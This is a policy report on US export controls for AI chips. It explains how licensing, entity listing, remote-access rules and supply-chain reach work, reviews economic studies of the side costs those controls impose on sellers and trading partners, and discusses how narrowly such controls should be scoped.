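# Limiting the economic damage of AI export controls: narrow scope, periodic review and coordination with trading partners

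## How do export controls on AI technology work, and who bears their side costs?

An export control requires government permission before goods, software or technical know-how go to a foreign place or person. Governments apply these controls mainly to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Artificial intelligence (AI) chips are dual-use because the same processor can train a translation program or help guide a weapon. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and many of the machines needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls. It justifies them by citing the military and intelligence uses of large AI models, including battlefield decisions, cyberattacks, chemical weapons and the surveillance of dissidents,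 according to RCR Wireless' *US further limits China's chip advancements* (2024).

The controls also impose financial costs on people they do not target, and the argument over those costs is much older than AI. The US Congressional Research Service (2003) described two camps in debates over export law. One wanted looser controls and warned of lost competitiveness, market share and jobs, while the other held that security had to come first. The first camp also argued on security grounds that damage to American industry could weaken the country the controls were supposed to protect.

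### The licence requirement

A seller whose export requires a licence must apply to BIS and get approval before shipping. Each entry in BIS's Commerce Control List has a code, a technical description and a reason for control. The most powerful AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Most trade needs no application, because ordinary consumer goods generally fall outside the list. BIS also grants licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

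Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the product, the destination, the customer and the use. A listed chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose, and group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive specified items only under licence. End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the item, so they can apply even in countries where the sale would otherwise need no licence.

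Much then depends on how BIS judges the applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless there is a special reason to grant it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers describe this policy as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, BIS judges each application on its merits. In October 2023 BIS also adopted a presumption of approval for some products that face foreign competition. A change of review policy can open a market while the licence requirement stays in place. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States first tests the chips.

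### One chip sale, from design to data centre

Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys several thousand of them to rent out computing time.

Export law applies even before a chip is made. If an American company shows controlled design technology to one of its engineers who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, that counts as an export to China, even though nothing leaves the building. Lawyers call this a deemed export. SEMI (2026), an association of chip-industry suppliers, defines it as the disclosure of controlled technology or source code in the United States to a person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Disclosure can happen through an e-mail, a telephone call, access to a computer or a factory tour. A similar concept, the deemed re-export, covers disclosures abroad to nationals of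 a third country.

US export controls can cover a chip made in Taiwan that never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a law firm's commentary on later additions to the rule, stresses that an item with no American parts can still need an American licence because the factory used a machine of American design. BIS separately has jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain more than a set share of US content, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for sanctioned destinations. For AI chips the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, and a chip remains under US control after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

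Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the product and its destination. Before 19 November 2026, the sale to the Malaysian operator would generally not have needed a licence if the operator had no Chinese parent. On that date, an interim final rule (a regulation that takes effect at once and is opened to public comment afterwards) added licence requirements for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on the ground that they present a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. If the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, the seller does not need a licence but must file monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

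The seller must also check the operator's name against the Entity List. This check is complicated because listed companies own other companies. In September 2025 BIS began applying the restrictions automatically to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended this "affiliates rule" in November 2025 after trade talks with China (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The Federal Register notice (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, but PolicyRisk's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, a page that tracks federal notices, lists an extension to 10 January 2027. While the suspension lasts, an unlisted subsidiary does not fall under the Entity List merely because its parent does.

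The remaining trigger concerns the operator's own customers. Companies with headquarters in China could not buy the best AI chips, but they appeared able to rent time on them abroad, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links that practice to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of advanced chips. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a licence wherever the seller knows that a data centre will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. Sellers cannot satisfy this test by not asking, because BIS expects them to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers, and treats an operator's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping.

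The duties continue after delivery. US law covers the Malaysian operator's sale of the servers to a firm in another country (a re-export) or to another firm in Kuala Lumpur (an in-country transfer). An operator that begins with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese tenant also needs permission from BIS for the change of use, even though the chips have not moved.

### Timeline

Most of these requirements date from the past four years, and Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes them as growing "in fits and starts". In October 2022 BIS restricted advanced chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts for China. In October 2023 it added less powerful chips and, to stop diversion, extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024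 it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more tools and 140 Entity List entries. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May it announced that it would not enforce it. It issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 and suspended it in November. In January 2026 it eased the review policy for the H200, and in November 2026 it placed controls on remote access to chips and formally removed the Diffusion Rule.

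### Intended losses and collateral costs

A collateral cost is an economic loss that a control causes without denying anything to its intended target. If BIS refuses a sale to a Chinese military laboratory, the seller's lost revenue is an intended loss, because blocking such sales is the purpose of the control. If the same rule makes the seller lose an order from a hospital or a person buying a graphics card for video games, the loss is collateral. A company's total lost sales include both kinds of loss, so they cannot by themselves measure the collateral cost.

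Under this definition, when BIS grants a licence, the whole cost of the application and the delay is collateral, because nothing has been denied to anyone. The loss from backfill, where a supplier in another country makes the sale that the control stopped, is also collateral, because the target still gets its chips while the American seller loses the order. A Malaysian operator that gives up a forbidden Chinese tenant suffers an intended loss, even though it is not itself the target, but the hours it spends proving that its other tenants are legitimate are a collateral cost.

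People disagree about which sales the controls are meant to block. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export administration, argued in December 2024 that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" creates a substantial risk that advanced chips will be diverted to military use. On that view, blocking an order from a Chinese hospital is at least partly intended, so a smaller share of the losses is collateral. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the aim more broadly, as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain to develop frontier AI for military and civilian purposes alike. A lost sale to a commercial Chinese AI developer would then be intended too. Even the November 2026 rule leaves some civilian use outside the target, since it exempts computing that serves only a qualifying commercial recommender system (software that chooses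 which videos or products to show a user), provided that the company relying on the exemption files a notice with BIS. Two analysts with the same sales figures can therefore reach very different estimates of collateral cost, depending on which lost sales they count as intended.

### Who bears the collateral cost

Sellers bear the side costs of export controls most directly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chip companies, reports that overseas markets account for 75 per cent of US chip sales and argues that the industry needs this income to pay for research and new factories (SIA, 2024). The figure covers all chips and all foreign countries, so it measures how much the industry depends on trade, not how much the controls put at risk. Still, the controls could plausibly reduce research spending, because a chip design costs nearly the same to develop whether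 the company sells it in one market or fifty, and a lost market leaves less money for the next design. Suppliers of parts and tools also lose orders, and workers at both the suppliers and the chip companies may lose their jobs.

Export controls can burden firms in allied countries even though their own governments did not write the rules. Under the December 2024 rules, BIS claims authority over foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American chip, and it tells exporters to presume that every foreign-made chipmaking machine contains one. The restriction applies only to sales to certain destinations and listed factories, but a Korean or Dutch manufacturer has to establish that a given sale falls outside it. The November 2026 rule similarly burdens chip designers by requiring a licence for transfers of certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies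 as "authorized". The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, and it expects immediate disruption for those without prior approval. When an Israeli company designs a chip for a European customer, the disruption delays the transfer without denying China any technology.

Foreign customers face delays, higher prices or second-best equipment. A Brazilian university that orders AI servers now waits for a licence, whatever its own record, because BIS fears diversion through Brazil. BIS has said that it will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls, so a buyer's chances of getting a licence depend partly on its government's conduct.

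Compliance costs are easier to miss than lost sales. A company using the exemption for American-owned buyers in the five countries must file a monthly report listing the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the computing power, the quantity and the date. Others must trace the ownership of their customers' customers. Legal uncertainty adds to these costs. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls that reading contestable, but data centres that took the opposite view now have to consider whether they face penalties for past business. Small exporters bear a heavier burden because they cannot spread the cost of lawyers and screening software over as many sales as large firms can.

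### The legal aim and the three design choices

Congress addressed these costs in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the controls. Its policy statement (50 U.S.C. § 4811) calls for "full consideration of the impact on the economy of the United States" before the government uses export controls, a phrase Congress had also used in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The statement also limits controls to what is necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm US security, and to significantly further foreign policy or meet international obligations.

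The sentence requires officials to consider economic harm, but it doesn't limit how much they may accept or say how to measure it. It also refers only to the American economy. Losses to an Israeli designer or a Brazilian university are covered only indirectly, by later paragraphs on cooperation with other governments. A more demanding paragraph requires the government to continually evaluate how its controls affect American technological leadership and competitiveness, and to apply the results when it imposes controls. But the same statement also lists preserving US military superiority among its purposes, and officials may use their powers only to further all the listed objectives. The Act leaves officials to resolve conflicts between those objectives.

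Three design choices can reduce the side costs of export controls, and the policy statement contains support for each. The first is narrow scope, which means limiting the products, countries, customers, uses or quantities a control covers. The statement favours a focus on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat. The second is periodic review. A review clause requires the authority to reassess a control at set times, while a sunset clause ends the control on a set date unless the authority renews it. The statement calls for regular updating of the control list, though the Act contains no general sunset clause. The third is coordination, which means persuading trading partners to adopt matching controls. The statement describes these as the most effective kind, because a control that only one country applies to widely available goods does less to keep them from the buyer.

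## How large are the costs?

Estimates of what US export controls cost American companies range from $130 billion in lost share value to no visible harm. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measured different things (share prices, sales, research budgets, jobs) at different groups of companies. None of the main estimates separates intended losses from collateral ones, so they don't show how much a better-designed rule would have saved.

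### American suppliers of listed Chinese companies

Four economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst produced the most detailed estimate. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised February 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happens to American companies after BIS puts one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list.

The economists collected by hand the Chinese entries on the Entity List and two other BIS lists. The Military End User List names organisations that BIS thinks likely to put goods to military use, and the Unverified List names buyers whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to check. Together the three lists contained 732 separate Chinese organisations, about a third of them universities and other institutions. To find their American suppliers, the economists used FactSet Revere, a commercial database that records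 which company supplies which and when each relation began and ended. It linked 92 of the listed organisations to 358 suppliers, 176 of which were supplying a listed organisation around the time it was listed.

The economists compared each affected supplier with other American companies that exported to China, belonged to the same industry and size group, and had no listed customer at the time. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it, and estimated the control's effect as the change at the affected suppliers minus the change at the comparison companies. Looking at the affected suppliers alone would have been misleading, because other events, including the tariff war of 2018 and 2019, disrupted trade with China in those years.

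The share price estimate is based on 250 cases in which a listing affected a supplier, involving 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. It uses abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that general market movements do not explain. In the 20 days after a listing, the affected shares had an abnormal return of minus 2.5 per cent. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156.

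This total is a one-off fall in the companies' market value, which includes profits investors expected many years ahead. Adding it to a year's lost sales would count the same loss twice. Results also varied widely around the average, and in a quarter of cases the supplier's shares beat the benchmark by 2.4 per cent or more. Investors outside the industry shared the losses. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2025) found lower returns and higher volatility at US mutual funds that held the affected shares.

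Relative to the comparison companies, the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 per cent, their workforce by 6.6 per cent and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Banks reduced their term loans to the suppliers and charged them higher interest margins. The suppliers did not cut spending on buildings and equipment. Crosignani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. They did not measure research spending.

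### Lost customers that BIS had not listed

After a listing, the number of relations the suppliers ended with unlisted Chinese customers also rose by 50 to 75 per cent relative to the comparison companies. Over the whole sample, an affected supplier ended only about one such relation every two years.

Affected suppliers also took on fewer new Chinese customers. Crosignani and colleagues put the fall at 60 to 68 per cent, and they repeat that figure in *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), their summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. Their regression table implies a smaller but still large fall of about 38 to 41 per cent, because they convert a coefficient b into a percentage change with the formula e^b − 1 and their coefficients are −0.47 and −0.52. Dropping the minus signs would produce roughly the published numbers.

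The economists suggest two reasons for the wider retreat from China. A supplier may fear that an unlisted customer will resell the goods to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable for a violation. It may also expect BIS to list more of its customers later. A short list can therefore impose broad collateral costs, because sellers who cannot tell which customers are safe may avoid the whole market.

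The suppliers did not make up the loss elsewhere. Their total number of customers fell by about 13 per cent, and they did not gain customers in the United States in the three years after a listing. The share of their customers in Europe and allied Asian countries did not rise either. The American share did rise, but only because Chinese customers had left.

The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Existing suppliers in allied countries, a group that includes the Dutch toolmaker ASML, earned 14 to 17 per cent more revenue than comparable companies. Some of the sales that American companies lost therefore went to competitors. The data cover only supplier relationships and total revenues, so they cannot show whether the replacements were as good as the American products.

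### Why $130 billion is not the cost of the AI chip rules

Commentators sometimes attribute the $130 billion to the chip controls that began in October 2022. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes it to "the new controls". *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes the New York Fed paper as the only prominent study that had quantified the effect of the chip controls on the US semiconductor industry.

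The study measures the effect of adding named organisations to lists, in cases going back to 2010. The suppliers it covers come from several industries, mainly electronics and industrial machinery. The October 2022 rule instead requires a licence for chips above a performance threshold, whichever Chinese company buys them. A threshold could cost more than a list because it covers every Chinese customer. It could also cost less because sellers know which products are controlled and can design slower chips that fall outside the rule. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

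The choice of cases may also make the estimates somewhat high. BIS often lists subsidiaries of the same Chinese group at different times, so one supplier can be affected by several listings. For the figures on customers and accounts, Crosignani and colleagues kept such a supplier only if the first listing hurt its share price most, which removed 17 of the 156 cases. They report broadly similar but noisier results when they put those cases back.

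Evidence on other kinds of control is thinner but also points to losses. In *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) studied US controls on specific semiconductor products rather than on listed companies. They found that US chip exports fell, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. These product controls are closer in design to the chip thresholds, but the study measures only trade over a short period, not profits or research.

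In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) examined the US controls imposed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies became less likely to send the targeted goods to Russia, as intended. They also exported less of their other products and sold less to other destinations, and their average payroll fell. These spillovers resemble those the New York Fed study found among Chinese customers, though the Russian controls applied to a whole country. Basker and Kamal also found that the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so such spillovers could now affect more trade.

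### ITIF's projection of lost research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants chip controls kept to a minimum, published a projection in November 2025 of what wider controls would do to research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* begins with world chip sales of $630.5 billion in 2024. Buyers in China accounted for 24 per cent of this, or $151.3 billion, and American companies supplied 50.7 per cent of the Chinese purchases, which makes about $77 billion. American chip companies spent 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research and development (R&D) that year. The calculation is then:

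lost R&D = 17.7% × share of China sales lost × $77 billion

ITIF estimates that if American companies lost all their Chinese sales, their R&D spending would fall by about $14 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of the $56.2 billion the industry spent in 2024. It repeated the calculation for three smaller losses.

| Case | China sales lost, by assumption | Lost revenue | Lost R&D | Lost chip-industry jobs |
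|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | over 8,000 |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | about 20,000 |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | over 40,000 |
| Full decoupling | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | over 80,000 |

The cases differ only in the share of Chinese sales that ITIF removed. ITIF assumed these shares, including the 10 per cent in the Entity List case, which it did not estimate from the purchases of listed companies. Because lost research is always 17.7 per cent of lost sales, halving the share removed also halves the lost research. Job losses are proportional to lost sales too, since ITIF divided lost revenue by revenue per employee. The table therefore gives a sense of scale, but it is not evidence that a narrow control costs less for each sale it blocks.

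Actual costs may not follow that line. If sellers avoid unlisted customers, as they did in the New York Fed study, the Entity List case could cost more than a tenth of full decoupling. A small loss of sales of very profitable AI chips could also reduce research budgets more than a larger loss of sales of cheap ones. Costs could be lower if companies protect their research when sales fall. ITIF instead expected them to spend a smaller share of revenue on R&D, which is why it calls its constant 17.7 per cent conservative.

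The projection is also of little use for estimating the cost of controls on AI chips in particular. ITIF assumed that American companies hold the same share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, though it acknowledged that the real share varies. It also left out the foreign direct product rule and assumed that other countries' companies would pick up all the lost sales. Under full decoupling, South Korean companies would gain $20.6 billion, European Union companies $15.3 billion and Chinese companies $9.1 billion. If foreign companies did replace all the lost sales, the whole $77 billion would be a collateral cost. Full replacement seems more plausible for ordinary memory chips than for advanced AI chips, because US rules on advanced AI chips also cover products made in Taiwan.

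ITIF describes full decoupling as hypothetical and says the United States has imposed only limited controls. For later years, it assumed the lost sales would have kept growing at their recent average rate, which raises the research loss to $15.3 billion in the fifth year and $16.6 billion in the tenth.

### Research spending after the controls

If the controls had cut research as ITIF's method implies, affected companies should have reduced their R&D or expanded it more slowly than others. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher looked for this effect in the 30 companies of the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks leading chip firms. He read their earnings calls to decide which companies the controls had affected, then compared R&D spending in the two years before and the two years after each of two controls.

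After the May 2019 export-control listing of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, affected and unaffected companies both increased their R&D by about 30 per cent. Patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others. After the October 2022 chip controls, R&D rose by 68 per cent at affected companies and 27 per cent at the rest. Schumacher had no patent figures for the later period because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after filing.

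He offers several explanations for the second result. The 2022 controls mostly affected companies selling into the AI boom, so their revenue had grown faster anyway. Governments were announcing subsidies for chip companies at the same time. The affected companies also kept their most advanced customers and suppliers, and many had large enough profits and market shares to absorb a setback.

The AI boom is the most serious problem with using the study as proof that the controls were harmless. The October 2022 rule applied to the products whose sales were growing fastest, so the comparison mixes the effects of the rule and the boom. R&D might have risen by 80 per cent without the controls, and the study could not detect the shortfall. Schumacher also weighted every company equally and relied on executives to say in public whether a control had affected them, although executives have reasons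 to sound confident to investors.

Even so, the result counts against a simple version of ITIF's argument, because losing access to some Chinese customers did not stop these companies from quickly increasing their research budgets. The study does not contradict the New York Fed paper, which found lower revenue and employment across a wider set of industries and did not measure R&D. CSIS warns policymakers not to take its findings as an endorsement of indiscriminate new controls, and recommends that the government regularly analyze the economic impact of existing ones.

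### Nvidia and the shortage of AI chips

A sudden rule change in April 2025 led Nvidia to record a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and for purchases it had already agreed to make (Nvidia, 2025). The H20 was a slower AI chip that the company had designed for China to fit below the US performance limits. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip there.

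Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter the export rule took effect, before the rule applied. It lost $2.5 billion of sales in the same quarter because of the rule, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Crushes Earnings On Huge Data Center And Gaming Demand*, and expected the halt to cut the next quarter's revenue by about $8 billion. Washington later relaxed the rule.

If the purpose was to keep H20 chips out of China, Nvidia's missed sales were intended. Much of the $4.5 billion charge was avoidable, because a rule announced before Nvidia ordered the chips would have denied China the same computing power without leaving unsold stock. But early notice also gives Chinese buyers time to stock up before the rule starts.

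Nvidia's total revenue still reached $44.1 billion in the quarter of the H20 charge, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 per cent in a year. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that. The company forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

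Nvidia might have earned still more with China open, so these figures do not show that the controls cost nothing. They do fit the argument, often made by supporters of the controls, that a lost sale costs little while chips are scarce. For example, a chip might cost $10,000 to make and sell to a Chinese customer for $30,000. If the seller has spare capacity, blocking that sale costs it $20,000 in profit. If the seller can make only a fixed number of chips and another customer is waiting to pay $29,000, it loses only $1,000, and the other customer gets its chip sooner. ITIF's formula counts every blocked sale as lost revenue for the industry, even when another customer buys the chip.

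The New York Fed study found that suppliers did not replace their lost customers, but most of those suppliers were not selling AI chips during a boom. A machine maker with idle capacity, or with a product built for one customer, has no other buyers waiting. Scarcity did not fully protect Nvidia either, because the company could not simply sell its H20 stock to American customers who wanted faster chips, though it could use future manufacturing capacity for other products.

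Chip scarcity also becomes a weaker defence of export controls over time, because suppliers respond to it by expanding. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, and that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts. This is indirect evidence that supplies are tight. It also suggests that a company expecting Chinese orders could contract for more capacity. If so, over several years the lost market would mean fewer chips made and sold, rather than the same chips sold to other buyers.

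Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, and two CSIS officials disagree about how much lost sales matter. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, Macchiavelli argues that controls reduce the profits of the companies whose technology the government wants to protect and weaken US leverage by pushing China towards its own suppliers. The CSIS officials, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, reply that companies do lose sales, but that their position relative to foreign competitors is the better measure. They think the greater danger is that a foreign rival serves China instead, helps it reach the technological frontier and leaves American companies facing stronger competition elsewhere.

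Scarcity does little to reduce that danger. Sales to a waiting customer in Texas can replace this year's revenue from a Chinese buyer, but the Chinese buyer may still learn to build its systems around another company's chips and keep using them when supply recovers. The cost would then appear years later and be hard to trace to the control.

### Retaliation

China can also impose losses in response to US restrictions. In 2023 the Chinese government banned products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker, from critical infrastructure. ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China. Such losses can fall on companies whose sales the US controls did not restrict.

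China's restrictions on rare earths spread the damage much further. These metals are used in strong magnets for electric motors, cars, wind turbines and weapons. On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and the requirement covered sales to every country, so manufacturers outside the chip industry had to wait for Chinese permits. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and European car-parts makers also reported that production lines had stopped.

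The chip controls did not cause all of these losses. China imposed its licensing requirements two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, which were the immediate trigger. Officials who design export controls still have to allow for retaliation, because China can use the same licensing system in a dispute over chips, and it announced broader rare-earth measures in October 2025.

The studies of direct losses would miss most of this damage. Ford does not sell AI chips, so none of them would count it as an affected company. The New York Fed method would also miss any damage from China's retaliation that fell equally on affected suppliers and comparison companies, because it subtracts one group's losses from the other's.

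Retaliation can also reduce the security benefit of a control. Girishankar and Borman link the Trump administration's reversal of some chip restrictions in 2025 to China's easing of its rare-earth restrictions, and they object to using export controls as leverage in trade talks. If their account is right, China's pressure led the United States to allow sales that it had previously judged too dangerous.

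## Which products should be controlled?

Keeping the list of controlled products short is the oldest proposal for reducing the economic damage from export controls. Officials have found this hard, because almost every useful technology has some military use.

### From the Bucy report to "small yard, high fence"

In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that the United States was concentrating its controls on the wrong exports. The group, chaired by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip company Texas Instruments, thought a Soviet factory gained far more from learning how to make an American product than from owning a finished one. The Bucy report therefore recommended tight control of design and manufacturing know-how and of "keystone" equipment, the few machines on which a production line depends, with looser rules for most finished goods. Congress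 took up the idea in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, a list that ran to hundreds of pages within a few years.

Scholars could not agree on what counts as a "strategic good" either. The political scientist David Baldwin wrote in 1985 that the dispute had already lasted thirty years. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) groups the competing definitions by whether they emphasise a good's military usefulness, the lack of substitutes for it, or the economic advantage a country gains from the industry that makes it.

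The Bucy report's idea later reappeared under new names. In 2010 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, called for higher walls around fewer items, and by 2018 some China specialists were using the phrase "small yard, high fence". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted the phrase in 2022 to describe government policy. The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and the height of the fence is the strictness of the controls.

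In his speeches that autumn, Sullivan also said the United States should seek the largest possible lead over its rivals in important technologies. It had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. The new goal was hard to reconcile with a small yard, because almost any input that helps a rival catch up threatens such a lead, whether or not an army uses it.

Paul Triolo, who works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the policy became broader than its slogan suggests because the administration named chips, chipmaking tools, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as security concerns, which brought whole supply chains within its scope. He also says that officials did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 controls.

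His broadest complaint mixes export controls with other policies, since the US has restricted Chinese electric cars and batteries mostly through tariffs and import limits. His criticism of the chip rules is more specific. In October 2022 BIS classed factories making logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already moved to 7 and 5 nanometres. Officials could reply that an older process may still produce useful AI chips. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip of 2017, was made on a 12-nanometre process. But if the test is whether a product is useful rather than whether it is advanced, many more products would qualify for control.

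### A test for each product

A simple test of whether to control a product compares the sales that officials want to stop with the harmless sales that the control would also stop. The following hypothetical example assumes that the government refuses every sale of a controlled product. "Worrying users" are the buyers whom officials want to deny.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $10 billion | $2 billion |
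| Share sold to worrying users | 5% | 60% |
| Sales denied to worrying users | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Harmless sales lost | $9.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Harmless sales lost per dollar denied | $19 | $0.67 |

Controlling product B denies worrying users more than twice as much and blocks less than a tenth as many harmless sales. If a fraction s of sales goes to worrying users, a control blocks (1 − s) / s dollars of harmless sales for each dollar it denies them. That is $4 when s is 20 per cent and $1 when it is 50 per cent. Total sales cancel out of the formula, so market size alone does not settle whether a product belongs on the list.

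The result depends heavily on which users are considered a concern. AI chips may resemble product A if the concern is limited to military laboratories, but product B if it extends to every Chinese developer of frontier models.

The test also has to account for buyers who can switch to substitutes. Suppose half of product B's worrying users could replace it with an older model, a larger number of weaker chips or another supplier's product. The control would then deny worrying users only $0.6 billion of purchases, while the seller would still lose the other $1.4 billion in sales, or $2.33 per dollar denied.

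Even with that correction, the test gives every denied dollar the same weight. Denying a cheap component that a missile cannot work without may justify a loss of $19 per dollar denied, while denying an expensive product that is merely convenient may not justify a loss of 67 cents.

Officials can also divide a product before applying the test. Suppose product A comes in a fast version with $1 billion of sales, 40 per cent of them to worrying users, and an ordinary version with the rest of the product's sales. A control on the fast version alone would stop $0.4 billion of the $0.5 billion that worrying users spend on product A. It would cost $0.6 billion in harmless sales, or $1.50 per dollar denied to worrying users, instead of $19 for a control on the whole product. Officials use technical thresholds to try to divide products this way, and the thresholds work as long as worrying users cannot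 get what they need from the ordinary version.

### A formula for dual-use goods

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, developed a formal version of this test. In their model two countries trade with each other, and each has households and a defence department that both buy goods. Each government cares about its households' consumption and about the strength of its military relative to the other's. It can tax exports, which makes the foreign military's purchases more expensive but also costs civilian buyers and sellers. In the simplest version, the best tax on a good, as a share of the price the foreign buyer pays, is:

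tax share = (1 + m × s) / σ

Here s is the share of the good's export sales that goes to the foreign military, and m is the home country's military spending divided by the foreign country's. σ (sigma) measures how strongly foreign buyers cut their purchases when the price rises, so it is high for goods that are easy to replace. The 1 represents the ordinary gain that a country with market power could make by charging foreigners more, which is unrelated to security.

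If worrying users are treated as the foreign military, with m set at 1 and σ at 4, the formula adds 1.25 percentage points to the tax on product A and 15 points to the tax on product B for security. If σ were 8, meaning buyers could switch more easily, the addition for product B would fall to 7.5 points. A tax on an easily replaced good does little to weaken the foreign military, because the military buys something else.

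Alekseev and Lin then account for supply chains, because a taxed export can come back as part of an import. In their example of American chips sold to China, roughly 20 cents of each dollar of sales ends up with the Chinese military and roughly 10 cents returns to the United States inside electronics. When m is 1, the returning 10 cents cancels half of the security case for the tax.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so American officials cannot apply the formula directly. Alekseev and Lin describe a ban as the second-best choice when a government can only allow or ban a trade and the ideal tax would be high enough. The choice is hardest for goods whose ideal tax is moderate, because a ban is too harsh and free trade too lenient. Licensing gives officials some options between the two.

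To test their approach on real goods, Alekseev and Lin used American defence contracts and industry data to estimate how much of each product's output ends up with the US military, directly or through other goods. They divided this by a measure of how easily buyers can find substitutes. The resulting score matched the European Union's 2018 list of dual-use goods much better than the military's direct share of sales did, with fitted curves explaining 85 per cent and 35 per cent of the variation respectively. Officials already seem to take substitution into account, though a match with existing lists does not show that the lists are right.

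The score is a limited guide to AI chips. Cruise ships rank among the top fifteen goods, presumably because industry statistics group civilian shipyards with naval ones. The industry table describes the US economy in 2018, so it cannot show how much armies may come to depend on AI.

Alekseev and Lin's model also helps explain why lists grow, since it implies that a government that becomes more worried about war should restrict goods with a lower military share. The EU's list of dual-use customs categories doubled from 600 to 1,200 between 2007 and 2023, and after 2021 it spread towards goods with less military use. The 2022 update included air conditioners and refrigerators. A growing list may therefore reflect greater danger, a lower standard for inclusion, or both.

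### Models that support broader controls

Two other groups of economists reached conclusions more favourable to broad restrictions, because they counted benefits that do not depend on military use.

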